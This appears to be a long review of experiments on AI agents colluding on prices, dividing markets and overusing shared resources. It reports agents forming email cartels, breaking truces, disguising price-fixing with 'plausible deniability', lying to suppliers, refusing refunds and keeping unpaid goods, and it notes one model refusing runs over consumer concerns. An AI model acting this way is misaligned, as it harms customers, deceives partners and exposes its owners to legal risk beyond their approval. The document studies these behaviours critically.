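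Language models don't need such training because they have already learned a good deal about business from text. Fish and colleagues put agents based on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, into the same market. In each period, an agent received its unit cost, a price above which no customer would buy, its notes from the previous period, and a record of up to 100 past periods showing both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits. It then wrote its reasoning, updated its notes and set a price. The agents weren't told the demand formula or that their competitor was an AI system, and they could communicate only through prices.

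The researchers instructed each agent to maximise its user's long-run profit. In one version of the instructions, P1, they repeated this goal and added that the agent shouldn't do anything to undermine profitability. In the other, P2, they suggested trying risky or aggressive options and pointed out that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales. They ran each version 21 times, with 300 periods per run, and measured the last 50 periods.

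Prices were supracompetitive under both prompts. With P1 they were much higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and the sellers' profits came close to the monopoly level. With P2 the average price was 1.69 and the average profit was 0.286, for a profit index of about 0.55. When asked whether lower prices sell more, agents with P1 answered yes all 20 times, so P2 seems to have lowered prices by changing what the agents focused on rather than by giving them new information. A shopkeeper could easily have written either prompt without thinking about collusion.

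The high prices persisted when Fish and colleagues made demand fluctuate or gave one seller a better product. The wording of the instructions mattered more in an auction experiment, where two agents bid repeatedly for an item that both valued equally. In equilibrium, each should have bid the item's full value. The bidders' average profit was 11.5% of that value when the instructions mentioned that low bids save money, but only 0.6%, close to perfect competition, when they mentioned that high bids win more often.

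Fish and colleagues chose GPT-4, now an old model, because it was the only one of five models that could reliably find the best price for a seller with no competitors. Claude 2.1 refused to finish two of its three trial runs, in one case because its advice might take advantage of consumers. In February 2026, the researchers repeated the P1 experiment with GPT-5.2. The average price was 1.79 and the average profit was 0.272, for an index of 0.43. If two sellers had both charged 1.79 throughout, the index would have been 0.89, so prices must have varied a lot between sellers, periods or runs. GPT-5.2 is thus less consistent at keeping prices high than GPT-4 was, but its average price is still well above the Nash price.

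### What keeps the price up

Agents collude tacitly, in the strict sense, only if they avoid cutting their prices because they expect rivals to react, so high prices alone don't show tacit collusion.

Fish and colleagues looked for evidence in the agents' notes. Of 88,419 sentences of plans, only 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were about avoiding one. To test whether such sentences affect prices, the researchers rewound each run to one of periods 2 to 13, replaced one agent's plan with a warning about price wars, erased its other notes and let it choose again. Across 3,024 replays, the price rose by 0.039 on average. When they inserted advice to undercut instead, it fell by 0.038. Erasing the notes can't explain changes in opposite directions, so the content of the plans influences the price. But the effect is small compared with the 0.45 gap between the Nash and monopoly prices,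 and the replays cover only the first few periods, when the agents were still working out how to set prices.

Fish and colleagues also measured how the agents reacted to each other later in the runs. With P1, when one seller's price was 10 cents lower, the other's was about 1 cent lower in the next period. Because agents tend to stay near their own last price, the response to a lasting cut would build up to about 2 cents. Fish and colleagues interpret this as reward and punishment. The direction fits, but the response is too weak to explain the prices. Two very patient sellers that each expected the other to follow a fifth of any lasting price change would settle at about 1.56, far below the monopoly price. Perhaps a large cut would have provoked a much harsher response than the small ones in the data did. If not, something else was also keeping prices up, such as reluctance to experiment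 with lower ones.

Keppo and colleagues have more direct evidence. They used a smaller, openly available model, the 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and gave each agent a discount factor (δ) in its instructions. In ten runs with δ = 0.95, pairs of agents settled at an average price of 1.80, 22% above the Nash price. In ten runs with δ = 0, they settled at 1.47, almost exactly the Nash price. The theory of tacit collusion predicts this, since a seller that cares only about current profit has no reason to worry about a future price war.

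Fish and colleagues had less success with a vaguer instruction, which told agents that profit received sooner is always preferable to profit received later. The average price fell only from 1.689 with P2 to 1.685. The two results are compatible because a seller with a discount factor of 0.99 also prefers its money sooner, even though that discount factor is far above the threshold of 0.39.

When Keppo and colleagues repeated their tests with GPT-5-mini, the agents seemed much less strategic. Pairs with δ = 0 charged 1.05, barely above cost, and earned about a tenth of what they would have earned at the Nash price. Pairs with δ = 0.95 charged 2.31, so high that both would have earned more if they had both cut their prices. The instruction moved prices in the direction the theory predicts, but much too far. It may have made the agents favour high or low prices without working out what a rival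 would do.

### Sellers that differ

Keppo and colleagues think experiments with identical agents exaggerate the danger, because real firms have different aims, data and software. So they paired unequal agents. The table shows how far average prices were from the Nash price, and the profit-gain index two sellers would have if both charged that average price. For comparison, the monopoly price is 31% above the Nash price.

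| Pair of sellers | DeepSeek-R1: price | DeepSeek-R1: index | GPT-5-mini: price | GPT-5-mini: index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both patient | +22% | 0.91 | +57% | 0.14 |
| One patient, one with δ = 0 | +10% | 0.49 | +36% | 0.96 |
| One can't see its rival's past prices | +7% | 0.36 | +42% | 0.83 |
| Both with δ = 0 | about 0% | 0 | −29% | −1.75 |

With DeepSeek-R1, unequal patience cut the price rise by more than half, and unequal data cut it by about two thirds, but prices stayed above the competitive level. Because profit levels off near the monopoly price, sellers that charged 10% more than the Nash price still got about half of the possible profit gain.

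That remaining 10% is also more than the theory predicts. Future punishment can't deter a seller with δ = 0, so both prices should have fallen to the Nash level. In a typical run, the patient agent charged about 1.65 and the impatient one about 1.60, though the impatient seller's best reply for a single period was about 1.55. Charging too much cost it only about 1% of its profit. An agent that learns from noisy trial and error could easily overlook so small a loss, and customers would keep paying the higher prices even though neither seller was threatening to punish the other.

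The result for unequal data seems intuitive. The agent that couldn't see its rival's past prices stayed at about 1.60. Its rival tried higher prices, got no response and settled at about 1.55. Keppo and colleagues take this as support for the US Department of Justice's settlement with RealPage, which restricts the use of competitors' nonpublic information in pricing software. The connection is rather loose, because the experiment hid ordinary posted prices, which anyone can look up in most online shops.

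Differences in model size had almost no effect on prices. When the 32-billion-parameter model faced a 14-billion-parameter version, prices were still 21% above Nash, although they took 458 periods to settle, compared with 195 for pairs of equal size. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe, the larger model held a fairly steady price and the smaller one learned to follow it.

The GPT-5-mini results, from five runs per condition, don't fit very well with the paper's title, which describes collusion as fragile. Unequal pairs charged less than equal ones, but their prices were still 36% and 42% above Nash, which is higher than a monopolist would charge. Being different helped the sellers, since it brought their prices back down towards the most profitable level. Keppo and colleagues conclude that their main pattern holds for both models, but that is true only of the direction in which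 prices moved.

Mixing types of algorithm kept prices down better. When Keppo and colleagues paired a language model with a trained Q-learning agent, the two never settled within 1,000 periods. Prices ended 2% above the Nash equilibrium price if the Q-learning agent had stopped learning and 8% above if it hadn't. Because the runs didn't settle, these figures use the lowest price in the final period, so they understate what the average customer would have paid. Evidence from German petrol stations is consistent with this, since margins rose only where all local competitors had adopted pricing software.

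Fish and colleagues tested a smaller difference, in prompt wording alone, by pairing a P1 agent with a P2 agent. Both still charged supracompetitive prices, but the P2 agent charged less than the P1 agent and earned more.

### More than two sellers

Collusion should be harder in a larger group, because a seller that cuts its price has more customers to take from others. Keppo and colleagues report that groups of three patient agents charged 36% more than the Nash price, groups of four charged 11% more, and groups of five, which never settled, charged only 3% more.

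All of these percentages use the Nash price for two sellers, but that price falls as sellers join. Under the demand formula, it is about 1.37 for three sellers, 1.33 for four and 1.31 for five. Relative to those prices, the increases are about 46%, 23% and 15%, with the last again based on the lowest price in the final period. The three sellers' average of 2.00 is exactly what a monopolist with three versions of the product would charge. So collusion weakens beyond three sellers, but five sellers are further from full competition than the original figures suggest.

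Impatience can't explain why collusion weakens as the number of sellers grows. Sustaining the monopoly price requires a discount factor of at least about 0.49 with three sellers and 0.62 with five, and these agents had a discount factor of 0.95. They could have sustained a high price, but their written reasoning suggests that they had trouble settling on one together. Groups of three wrote about staying in line with competitors, while groups of five wrote more about being undercut.

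If the obstacle is coordination, agents that coordinate more easily might overcome it. Bichler and colleagues ran the same market once with three agents and once with four, all using Google's Gemini 3 Flash and the same instructions. The three agents kept undercutting each other and then resetting to a high price. After 74 periods, the four agents reached the highest price customers would pay and stayed there, sharing the profit equally. One run of each is too few to show that four agents collude better than three, but it is a reason not to assume that a market with four sellers is safe from collusion.

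### What the agents see

Bichler and colleagues tested whether the model or the software around it caused high prices. They first closely copied the set-up used by Fish and colleagues, in which each agent receives a list of past periods, including its rival's prices, and sets one price per period. In this set-up, agents using Gemini 3 Flash set prices at about the monopoly level.

They then changed parts of the set-up. Having the agent choose from a fixed list of prices made no difference, and neither did having it give probabilities for several prices. Hiding the rival's price roughly halved the gap between the average price and the Nash price, and so did replacing the list of past periods with a summary of how well each of the agent's own prices had done. When they combined both of these changes with probabilities for output and a decision only once every 50 periods, the average price fell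 to about 1.53, which is 13% of the way from the Nash price to the monopoly price.

Halving the price increase removes less than half of the sellers' gain, because a price halfway to monopoly still gives them 71% of it. The full set of changes brings that share down to about 21%. Each version had only five runs, with widely varying results, so the ranking of the changes is more reliable than the exact sizes of their effects.

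The contrast was even sharper in a second market, where the products are identical and the cheapest seller gets every customer. High prices should be very hard to maintain there, because the slightest undercutting wins the whole market. Bichler and colleagues first tried 28 pairings of standard learning algorithms in this market, and 25 ended at competitive prices, though some took millions of periods. Language-model agents that saw the full list of prices left customers with only 15% of the available surplus, compared with 95% when the same model had summaries and hidden prices.

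The agents' notes changed along with their prices. When the agents could see past periods in full, including the rival's prices, at least 96% of their notes discussed the rival, with remarks about avoiding price wars or restoring a high price. When they saw only summaries and the rival's prices were hidden, they had little basis for making threats or fearing them. No more than 6% of their notes then discussed the rival, and the notes were mainly about which prices had sold well.

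Mixed markets were less predictable. In one run, an agent with the full list competed with an agent that received summaries but could still see its rival's price. The first agent kept its price at the maximum. The second matched it two thirds of the time and charged one step less the rest of the time, which gave it 66% of the profit, and the first never punished it. Together they earned 98% of a monopolist's profit and customers paid almost the maximum price, but this barely counted as tacit collusion under the strict definition. When the researchers hid the first agent's prices from the second, the average price dropped from 0.36 to 0.26, still far above the cost of 0.10.

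The best-supported result from these experiments is that two agents built the same way, told to seek long-run profit and shown each other's prices, will charge more than the Nash price. This has appeared with several models from three companies, released over more than two years. How much more they charge depends on the wording of the prompt, the model and the number of sellers, and there is no good basis yet for predicting it. The markets are also very simple, with constant costs, no new competitors and one product per seller.

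Hiding prices from the agents and giving them different algorithms lowered prices most reliably, but a real market can't be relied on to provide either condition. Online prices are usually public, and a seller that can see them has little reason to keep them from its own agent. If many sellers in an industry buy the same pricing tool, they will also have the same kind of agent. A developer that tested only the underlying model could not predict whether prices would be high or low, because Gemini 3 Flash produced both near-monopoly and near-competitive prices, depending on choices that the tool's maker would normally make.

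## Explicit agreements between competing agents

The sellers in those pricing experiments could watch each other's prices but couldn't write to each other. An agent that runs a real business usually needs email to deal with suppliers and customers, and it can also use email to contact a competitor. If the two agree on prices or on who sells what, that is explicit collusion, even if the agreement is as informal as one seller writing "I'll stay at £10 if you do" and the other answering "fine".

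### What a message can do

Promises between competing sellers aren't binding. If two shops compete only once, each does better by undercutting the other, whatever the other has promised, so talking changes nothing. Talking matters when sellers compete repeatedly, because there are then many prices they could settle on. A seller with email can propose one. Without messages, sellers have to find one by trial and error, which the groups of five that Keppo and colleagues tested never managed.

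A seller that promises to keep its price at £10 is telling the others what it intends to do. A seller that expects its rivals to stay at £10 has less reason to cut its own price preemptively.

Messages also help sellers enforce a deal after they make it. If prices are public, sellers can see that a rival has dropped to £9, but not whether it is cheating or clearing old stock. A seller with email can ask, complain or threaten, whereas one without it must either tolerate possible cheating or risk starting a price war over a misunderstanding. If prices are hidden, sellers can report them to each other, though a cheat can lie. Sellers need more patience to sustain a cartel when they might miss a price cut, so anything that exposes cheating makes the cartel easier to sustain.

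### Anthropic's pricing game

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a game in which three to eight agents sold goods, each trying to maximise its own profit. Each agent paid a wholesale price of 10. Economists call this kind of price-setting game a Bertrand game. In the textbook version, where the goods are identical, competition pushes the price down to cost, or a penny above it, even with only two sellers.

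When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once. In round 1, one agent pointed out that they all had the same costs and that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and offered to coordinate who would cover which niches. By round 3, the agents had explicitly agreed on price floors. Three rounds are far too few to discover a cartel by trial and error, so the agents must have learned the idea in training.

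Anthropic then removed every direct channel, but the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public listings board. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, and it may well be, but the matching doesn't prove it, because full competition in the textbook game also leaves every seller charging the same price. Matching prices are probably a sign of collusion at 14 but not at 10.01. Anthropic doesn't report the prices, the model or the number of runs. The game is good evidence that agents can reach an agreement quickly, but it doesn't show how much customers lost or whether prices were higher with the private channel than with the listings board.

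Anthropic's explanation is that agents built on the same model tend to act alike, which removes the differences that normally keep sellers competing. But similar agents don't always cooperate. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma where they could communicate, Anthropic's agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their own rewards.

### Dividing a market

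Sharing out niches, as that agent proposed, is a form of market division, in which each seller takes a product, a region or a group of customers and stays away from the rest. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin, Ojha and colleagues, 2024) tested whether agents would divide a market when they could not send messages. Any collusion it found was therefore tacit, but its market is simple enough that one can calculate the value of an agreement to divide it.

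Two firms can each make products A and B. Firm 1 makes A for 40 and B for 50, and firm 2 makes A for 50 and B for 40. They choose quantities rather than prices, which economists call Cournot competition, and each product then sells for

p = 100 − Q/2,

where Q is the number of units that the two firms make in total. In the Nash equilibrium of a single round, both firms make both products, and each firm has about 64% of the market for the one it makes more cheaply. If they divide the market, each makes only its cheaper product and sets output as a monopolist would.

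| | Nash equilibrium | Divided market |
|---|---|---|
| Units sold of each product | 73.3 | 60 |
| Price | 63.3 | 70 |
| Profit per firm | 1,444 | 1,800 |
| Customers' surplus per product | 1,344 | 900 |

Customers lose a third of their surplus, and most of what they lose goes to the firms. Either firm could secretly return to the other's market, sell 20 units there, and earn an extra 200, or 11%, until the other firm retaliated. If retaliation means a permanent return to the Nash equilibrium, staying out is worthwhile for any firm with a discount factor of at least 0.36.

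Lin and colleagues paired two copies of the same model for 50 rounds, a number the agents didn't know. Each agent could see the previous 15 rounds and keep notes. In one run with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the agents divided the market completely, and customer surplus was about 73% of its Nash equilibrium level. If output was the same in both markets, the price was about 69 and each firm earned nearly the full monopoly profit. GPT-4.1 agents also divided the market when their costs differed by only 1 instead of 10.

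Many of the six models that Lin and colleagues tried could divide the market, but only a few also limited output enough to hurt customers. Specialising isn't harmful in itself, and a firm may have good reason to drop a product that its rival makes more cheaply. Lin and colleagues also encouraged specialising by telling agents that making none of a product might be justified, especially when its cost was high. They think the agents stayed out of each other's markets because they expected retaliation, and one GPT-4.1 agent did write a reminder to watch for "sudden retaliation". But a Claude 3.7 Sonnet agent considered returning to a market it had left, so not every agent treated the division as settled.

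### How Vending-Bench Arena works

The most detailed evidence on agreements comes from Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI agents run businesses. In its single-player test, which Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes, a model runs a simulated vending machine for a year, and its score is the bank balance at the end. Vending-Bench Arena puts several models into the same kind of simulation:

1. Each agent gets a machine at the same location, so they all compete for the same customers. As Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) explains, these customers almost always choose the cheapest option.
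2. Each agent finds suppliers, haggles over wholesale prices by email, stocks its machine, sets its prices and decides whether to pay refunds.
3. Agents can email each other, trade goods and transfer money. According to TechFeed, a Japanese news aggregator, agents in the July 2026 round knew that their rivals were AI systems, but human names hid which model was which.
4. Agents can complain to the management. In the July round, as TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) recounts, every complaint got the same automatic reply and nobody ever intervened.
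5. When the year ends, the agent with the most money wins.

According to TechRepublic, the agents were told to make more money than the other models. That goal gives them a much stronger reason to break their agreements than a goal of making as much money as possible would.

Reece (2026) quotes a TechCrunch passage about the July round, in which the agents were all buying drinks for $1.50 a bottle. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, with the promise that everyone would sell out at a profit within a couple of days. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14.

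Suppose three sellers serve 90 customers a day, all of whom buy the cheapest drink, and nobody runs out of stock. If all three keep to $2.15, each earns $19.50 a day. If one of them, Sol, charges $2.14, it earns $57.60 a day and the others earn nothing until they react. A seller that wants the most profit should still keep the deal if it expects a breach to start a permanent price war and its daily discount factor is at least 0.66. Any business that plans even a few weeks ahead is well above that. But a price war doesn't deter a seller that cares only about its lead over the others, because its lead is zero both during a price war and while the deal holds. Such a seller gains from even one day with a $57.60 lead, however patient it is.

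The Arena may therefore make agreements look less stable than they would be between real firms, which mostly want profit for its own sake.

### Results from one model to the next

The table lists Andon Labs' findings in order of the models' release. The row for Opus 4.6 relies on Claude World, a fan site that summarised the company's report, although Futurism also reported that this model had formed a cartel. "Internal simulations" are business simulations that Andon Labs runs separately from the Arena.

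| Model | Setting | Collusion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Arena, with Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 | Recruited all three rivals into a cartel |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 12 internal simulations | Cartels in 4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 12 internal simulations | Cartels in 9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 5 Arena games, with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 | The only model to propose a cartel |
| Claude Opus 5 | 6 Arena games | Proposed or joined cartels in all 6 |
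| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 | 4 Arena games | None |

Opus 4.6's cartel set a price of $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. Opus 4.8 formed cartels less often than its predecessors, but it still formed some, even though Anderson reported that the behaviour had disappeared after Anthropic changed its training. In one run, it accepted a rival's proposal and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. It also used messages to enforce agreements, warning one competitor that it and an ally had "far deeper reserves" for a price war and asking that competitor to restore its prices.

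Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) links Fable 5's higher rate of collusion partly to how much it wrote. Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, and the share of those emails that concerned coordination was more than twice as high. This implies more than twelve times as many coordination emails, yet Fable 5 formed cartels only about twice as often in the internal simulations. Twelve runs per model are too few to measure the difference in cartel rates precisely.

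A cartel forms only if other sellers agree to join. In the five Arena games with Fable 5, Opus 4.8 accepted invitations to collude and GPT-5.5 never did. When customers look for the lowest price, one seller that refuses can keep the others from charging much more than it does. But that seller can still charge more than a competitive price. It can price just below the cartel and take most of the customers, as Sol did at $2.14 while belonging to the cartel it undercut. Despite its cartels, Fable 5 finished behind both of its rivals in the Arena.

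In the July round, Opus 5 and Sol competed with Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all runs, Sol broke 2 and Kimi K3 broke 1. Judging which model was least reliable would also require the number of truces each one entered. According to TechFeed, Sol won the round with an average balance of about $7,400, compared with $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3.

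The $11,182 that news reports often cite for Opus 5 comes from the single-player test, where it had no rivals to collude with. TechRepublic mistakenly attributes it to the competition. Sol averaged $9,619 in the single-player test, less than Opus 5, but finished ahead of it in the competition. The differences are small compared with the variation between runs.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports no collusion in the September round. Opus 5.5 considered it about thirty times and rejected it each time. Neither newer models nor better performance has brought a steady trend towards or away from cartels, so results for one version are little guide to the next. Within four months, Anthropic's models went from forming cartels fairly often to forming them very often, and then to forming none. OpenAI's went from refusing every invitation to proposing a price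 floor, and then to not colluding.

### When sellers break their agreements

A cartel can harm customers even when its members cheat. Sol's breach saved its customers one cent a bottle, but they still paid 64 cents above the wholesale price. How much they lost depends on what drinks would have cost without the deal and on what happened after the breach.

Suppose drinks sell for $1.70 and 90 people buy one every day, whatever the price. A cartel raises the price to $2.15 for ten days, then collapses into a four-day price war at $1.55, after which the price returns to $1.70. Customers overpay by $405 while the cartel lasts and save $54 during the price war, so they lose $351 overall. If the cartel had collapsed into the same price war before anyone paid the higher price, customers would have saved $54.

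A test of harm to customers therefore has to record how high prices went and for how long. A count of broken truces doesn't show whether customers lost or gained, because eleven broken truces could be long cartels that eventually failed or agreements that never raised a price. Final balances aren't a good guide either. The three models in the September round didn't collude, yet each ended with more money on average than any model in July. They were different models, though, and may have run their businesses better.

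Cheating also hurts the principals of the rivals that kept their word. In the example with 90 customers, each of these rivals earns $19.50 a day less than it would have if the cartel had held. Measured against full competition, which would have left them almost no profit, they lose almost nothing. Most people wouldn't think a seller is owed its share of a cartel's profits, which is a reason to use the competitive baseline for sellers as well as customers. The lie still matters as evidence about the agent, because an agent that deceives its partners in a cartel may also deceive partners in an honest deal.

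### Is an agent that forms a cartel aligned?

An agent told only to make money is usually being unfaithful to its owner, as well as unethical, if it joins a cartel, even a profitable one. A faithful agent keeps within its owner's limits, including unstated ones, and someone who asks an agent to make money has not approved of theft. In the United States, an agreement to fix prices is a crime even if the sellers never carry it out, so an agent that emails a competitor to propose one puts its owner at risk whether or not the cartel lasts. Few owners would want an agent to take that risk without asking them.

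This limits Pierucci and colleagues' argument that agents dividing up a market are not individually misaligned. The argument is plausible for tacit division, which an owner may want and the law may allow. It is much weaker when the agents explicitly agree to divide the market, unless the owner would have approved.

In a simulation, the limits are harder to identify because no real owner faces prosecution. A model that suspects it is in a test may treat a cartel as a legitimate move in a game. Some of Opus 4.8's reasoning fits this. It noted that the simulation let competitors message each other and that the rules didn't seem to forbid coordinating prices, and it went ahead. Another time it turned down a cartel as "risky and probably against the rules". Andon Labs concluded that the model was mostly avoiding punishment, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had refused on ethical grounds. A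 model that refuses only to avoid punishment is likely to collude when it thinks it won't be penalized.

The same excuse is less convincing for Fable 5. In one run, it wrote that price-fixing was wrong and illegal "even in a simulation", but later pursued an agreement that it thought could pass as "market stabilization" with plausible deniability. An agent that believes its principal has allowed a deal has little reason to disguise it. Opus 5 likewise recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but still proposed price floors and ways to split up products.

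An agent that refuses to join a cartel can still behave badly in other ways. Opus 5.5 rejected collusion every time it considered it, but it invented price histories to get better terms from suppliers and refused refunds to customers. GPT-6 Sol didn't fix prices either, but it also lied to suppliers and kept goods it hadn't paid for. It won three of the four September games, with an average balance of $10,530.

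## Overuse of shared resources

When agents share a resource such as a fishery or a server, everyone needs them to limit their use together, and the danger is that they won't. In a price cartel, by contrast, the harm comes from the members' coordinated restraint, which raises prices for customers.

### Common pools and public goods

A common-pool resource is a shared resource that is hard to keep anyone from using, and whatever one party takes is gone for the others. Fish in an open lake are the standard example. It is also hard to keep anyone from benefiting from a public good, such as a flood wall, but one person's use doesn't reduce what is left for others. People tend to take too much from common-pool resources and contribute too little to public goods.

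Suppose a lake holds 100 tons of fish and five agents fish it. Whatever they leave doubles by the next month, up to 100 tons. If each agent takes 10 tons a month, 50 tons remain and grow back to 100, so they can do this forever. If each takes 12, the lake is empty by the end of month three.

| Month | Stock if each takes 12 | Each agent's catch so far | Catch so far if each takes 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
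| 1 | 100 | 12 | 10 |
| 2 | 80 | 24 | 20 |
| 3 | 40 | 32 | 30 |
| 4 | 0 | 32 | 40 |
| 12 | 0 | 32 | 120 |

The agents that overfish are ahead for three months, but over the year they catch 160 tons in total, compared with 600 for agents that show restraint.

Now suppose that four agents take 10 tons each and one takes 12. The 48 tons left in the lake grow to 96, so the group must catch 46 tons the next month, instead of 50, to bring the stock back to 100. If the agents share this 4-ton cut equally, each gives up 0.8 tons. The greedy agent still gains 1.2 tons, while the other four lose 3.2 tons in total. Someone who owned all five boats would lose 2 tons overall, so they wouldn't take the extra fish.

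Agents can also empty a lake because they miscoordinate. Suppose one firm owns all five boats, but each skipper thinks there are only four and takes 12.5 tons instead of 10. Telling the skippers the correct number of boats would fix this. In a social dilemma, better information about the others may not help, because an agent that knows the others will take 10 tons each can still gain by taking 12.

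### GovSim

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) turns this lake into a simulation called GovSim. Five copies of one model each choose a catch in private, then see what everyone took and discuss it. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses for good. Two other scenarios, about sheep on a pasture and factories on a river, use the same arithmetic.

The main measures are how many months the resource lasts, the share of runs in which it lasts all 12, and efficiency, which compares the total catch with 600 tons. (Agents that knew which month was the last could reach 650 by emptying the lake in it.)

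No model of the time sustained the resource in every run. GPT-4o did best, sustaining it in 8 of 15 runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 7 and GPT-4-turbo with 6. Eight models in the main comparison never sustained it for the full year and usually depleted it in the first month.

The groups may have failed mainly because the models couldn't work out the consequences of their own actions, rather than because they were greedy. When Piatti and colleagues asked each model on its own how much to harvest, even the best chose a sustainable amount no more than 30% of the time. Scores on this test accounted for 92% of the variation in how long the models' groups survived. So a test of one agent can predict a collective failure, at least when the failure has this cause. But the models ranged from very weak to fairly strong, so almost any test of general ability might have predicted survival well.

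GovSim's measure of over-usage can miss overfishing by the group because it counts a catch as excessive only if a single agent takes more than the whole group could safely take. In the 12-ton example, no agent does that, so measured over-usage is 0% even though the lake is soon empty.

### Newer models in a harsher lake

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) avoids this flaw by counting the rounds in which the group's total catch is too high. The study uses eight newer models, with five runs each, and a harsher fishery. Each agent needs 7 tons a round, and an agent that can't cover this from its catch and savings drops out permanently. At full capacity the lake can supply 50 tons a round, and five agents need only 35.

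Even so, only 21 of 40 runs reached round 12 without any agent starving. Claude Haiku 4.5 overfished in every round, and its lakes lasted 2.6 rounds on average. GPT-5.4 Mini succeeded in all five runs because each agent caught the 7 tons it needed. Mistral Large 3 never overfished, but on average only 1.6 of its five agents survived to the end. The others starved even though the lake had enough fish to feed them, so this model would have received a perfect score on a test that checked only whether the fish survived.

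These results aren't directly comparable with GovSim's because the rules differ, but they show that some recent models still overuse shared resources and that a lake can also be mismanaged in other ways.

### Strategies written in advance

Running a model for every decision gets expensive in large groups. Willis and colleagues can simulate groups of hundreds because their strategies are fixed programs. A model first describes each strategy in words, to suit an attitude such as "selfish" or "altruistic", and then turns it into code that plays all 20 rounds without calling the model again. The first version of the study, from February 2026, tested six models, and a revised version tested three, two of them newer.

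| Game | Cooperating | Defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | Contribute 1 unit, which doubles and goes to everyone equally | Keep the unit |
| Collective risk | Pay 1 unit into a fund that gives everyone 2 units if at least half pay | Keep the unit |
| Common pool | Take half of an equal share of the stock | Take a full equal share |

In the common-pool game, the stock starts at 4 units per player. If everyone cooperates, each player takes 2 units a round and the stock grows back, for a total of 40 units each over 20 rounds. If everyone defects, each gets 4 units in the first round and nothing afterwards. A single defector gains 2 units in the first round whatever the size of the group. In a group of four, the defection reduces the next round's stock by 16%, but in a group of 64 it reduces it by less than 1%, so the damage hardly affects the defector.

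People can also read the programs before anyone uses them. In the public goods game, a typical selfish strategy from GPT-5.4 Mini keeps its unit for the first two rounds. It starts to contribute once at least half of the other players have done so two rounds in a row, and it stops permanently after two consecutive rounds in which fewer than half contribute. A typical "benevolent" strategy from the same model contributes in the first round and continues as long as at least half the group contributed in the previous round.

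These rules determine what a group of four will do. If one player is benevolent and three are selfish, the benevolent player contributes once and stops because no one else contributes. If two are benevolent, each keeps contributing because the other does, and the two selfish players join them in round three and contribute until the final round. In a group of 64, the selfish players join in only once at least 32 players are benevolent.

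This helps explain why large groups do worse, since they are less likely to get enough cooperators by chance. If 40% of a population uses the benevolent strategy and groups form at random, a group of four has at least two benevolent players 52% of the time, but a group of 64 has at least 32 only about 7% of the time.

Large groups can also fail because their members coordinate badly. In the collective-risk game, some of GPT-5 Mini's strategies relied on players taking turns to contribute, such as even-numbered players contributing in even-numbered rounds. The instructions had ruled this out, and the other players didn't know about the arrangement. When those players didn't follow it, these strategies defected as punishment.

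### Copying whoever does best

Willis and colleagues then ask which agents people would choose if they could see how well other people's agents were doing. In the revised version, a user whose agent earned πᵢ looks at another user, whose agent earned πⱼ, and copies that user's choice of model and attitude with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β(πⱼ − πᵢ))),

where β is how strongly users react to a difference in payoff.

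Suppose β = 1 and two players in a public goods group of four contribute while the other two don't. In each round, contributors end up with 1 unit and non-contributors with 2. A contributor who compares payoffs with a non-contributor switches with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73%, while a non-contributor who compares payoffs with a contributor switches with probability 27%. Selfishness therefore spreads, even though all four would get 2 units if everyone contributed.

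Comparisons between players in different groups can favour cooperation. A contributor in a group of four contributors gets 2 units, and a non-contributor in a group with no contributors gets 1, so the non-contributor now has the 73% chance of switching to contributing. Small groups often differ this much by chance. Nearly all random groups of 64 have about the same mix as the population, so most comparisons favour the non-contributor.

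The table shows how much of the possible welfare the populations achieved by the end, from 0% (worst) to 100% (best). The revised figures come from simulations in which each agent played 16 games before users compared results.

| Game | February: groups of 4 | February: groups of 64 | Revised: groups of 4 | Revised: groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 20% | 12% | 63% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 52% | 20% | 57% | 23% |
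| Common pool | 73% | 5% | 90% | 14% |

Welfare was lower in the larger groups in every case, although the two versions used different models and copying rules. In the revised version, the share of users with a cooperative attitude also fell, from 19–54% in groups of four to 9–20% in groups of 64.

The results on which model's strategies become most common are much less stable across versions. In the February version, exploitative strategies from Claude Haiku 4.5 dominated nearly every population with groups of 64. In the revised version, selfish strategies from GPT-5.4 Mini were the most common in two of the three games, and Claude's were narrowly ahead in the third.

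Many populations were still changing when the simulations ended, although Willis and colleagues call the end points equilibria. Each February simulation stopped when one combination of model and attitude reached 75% of users, or after 200 generations. With groups of 64, all 100 public goods simulations reached 75%, compared with 20 of the collective risk simulations and 4 of the common pool simulations. Real users can't easily see what other people's agents earn, and they may stay with a familiar product even if it does a little worse.

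### Do reasoning models cooperate less?

Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Piedrahita, Yang et al., 2025) reports that these models become free-riders in public goods games, benefiting from other players' contributions without making their own.

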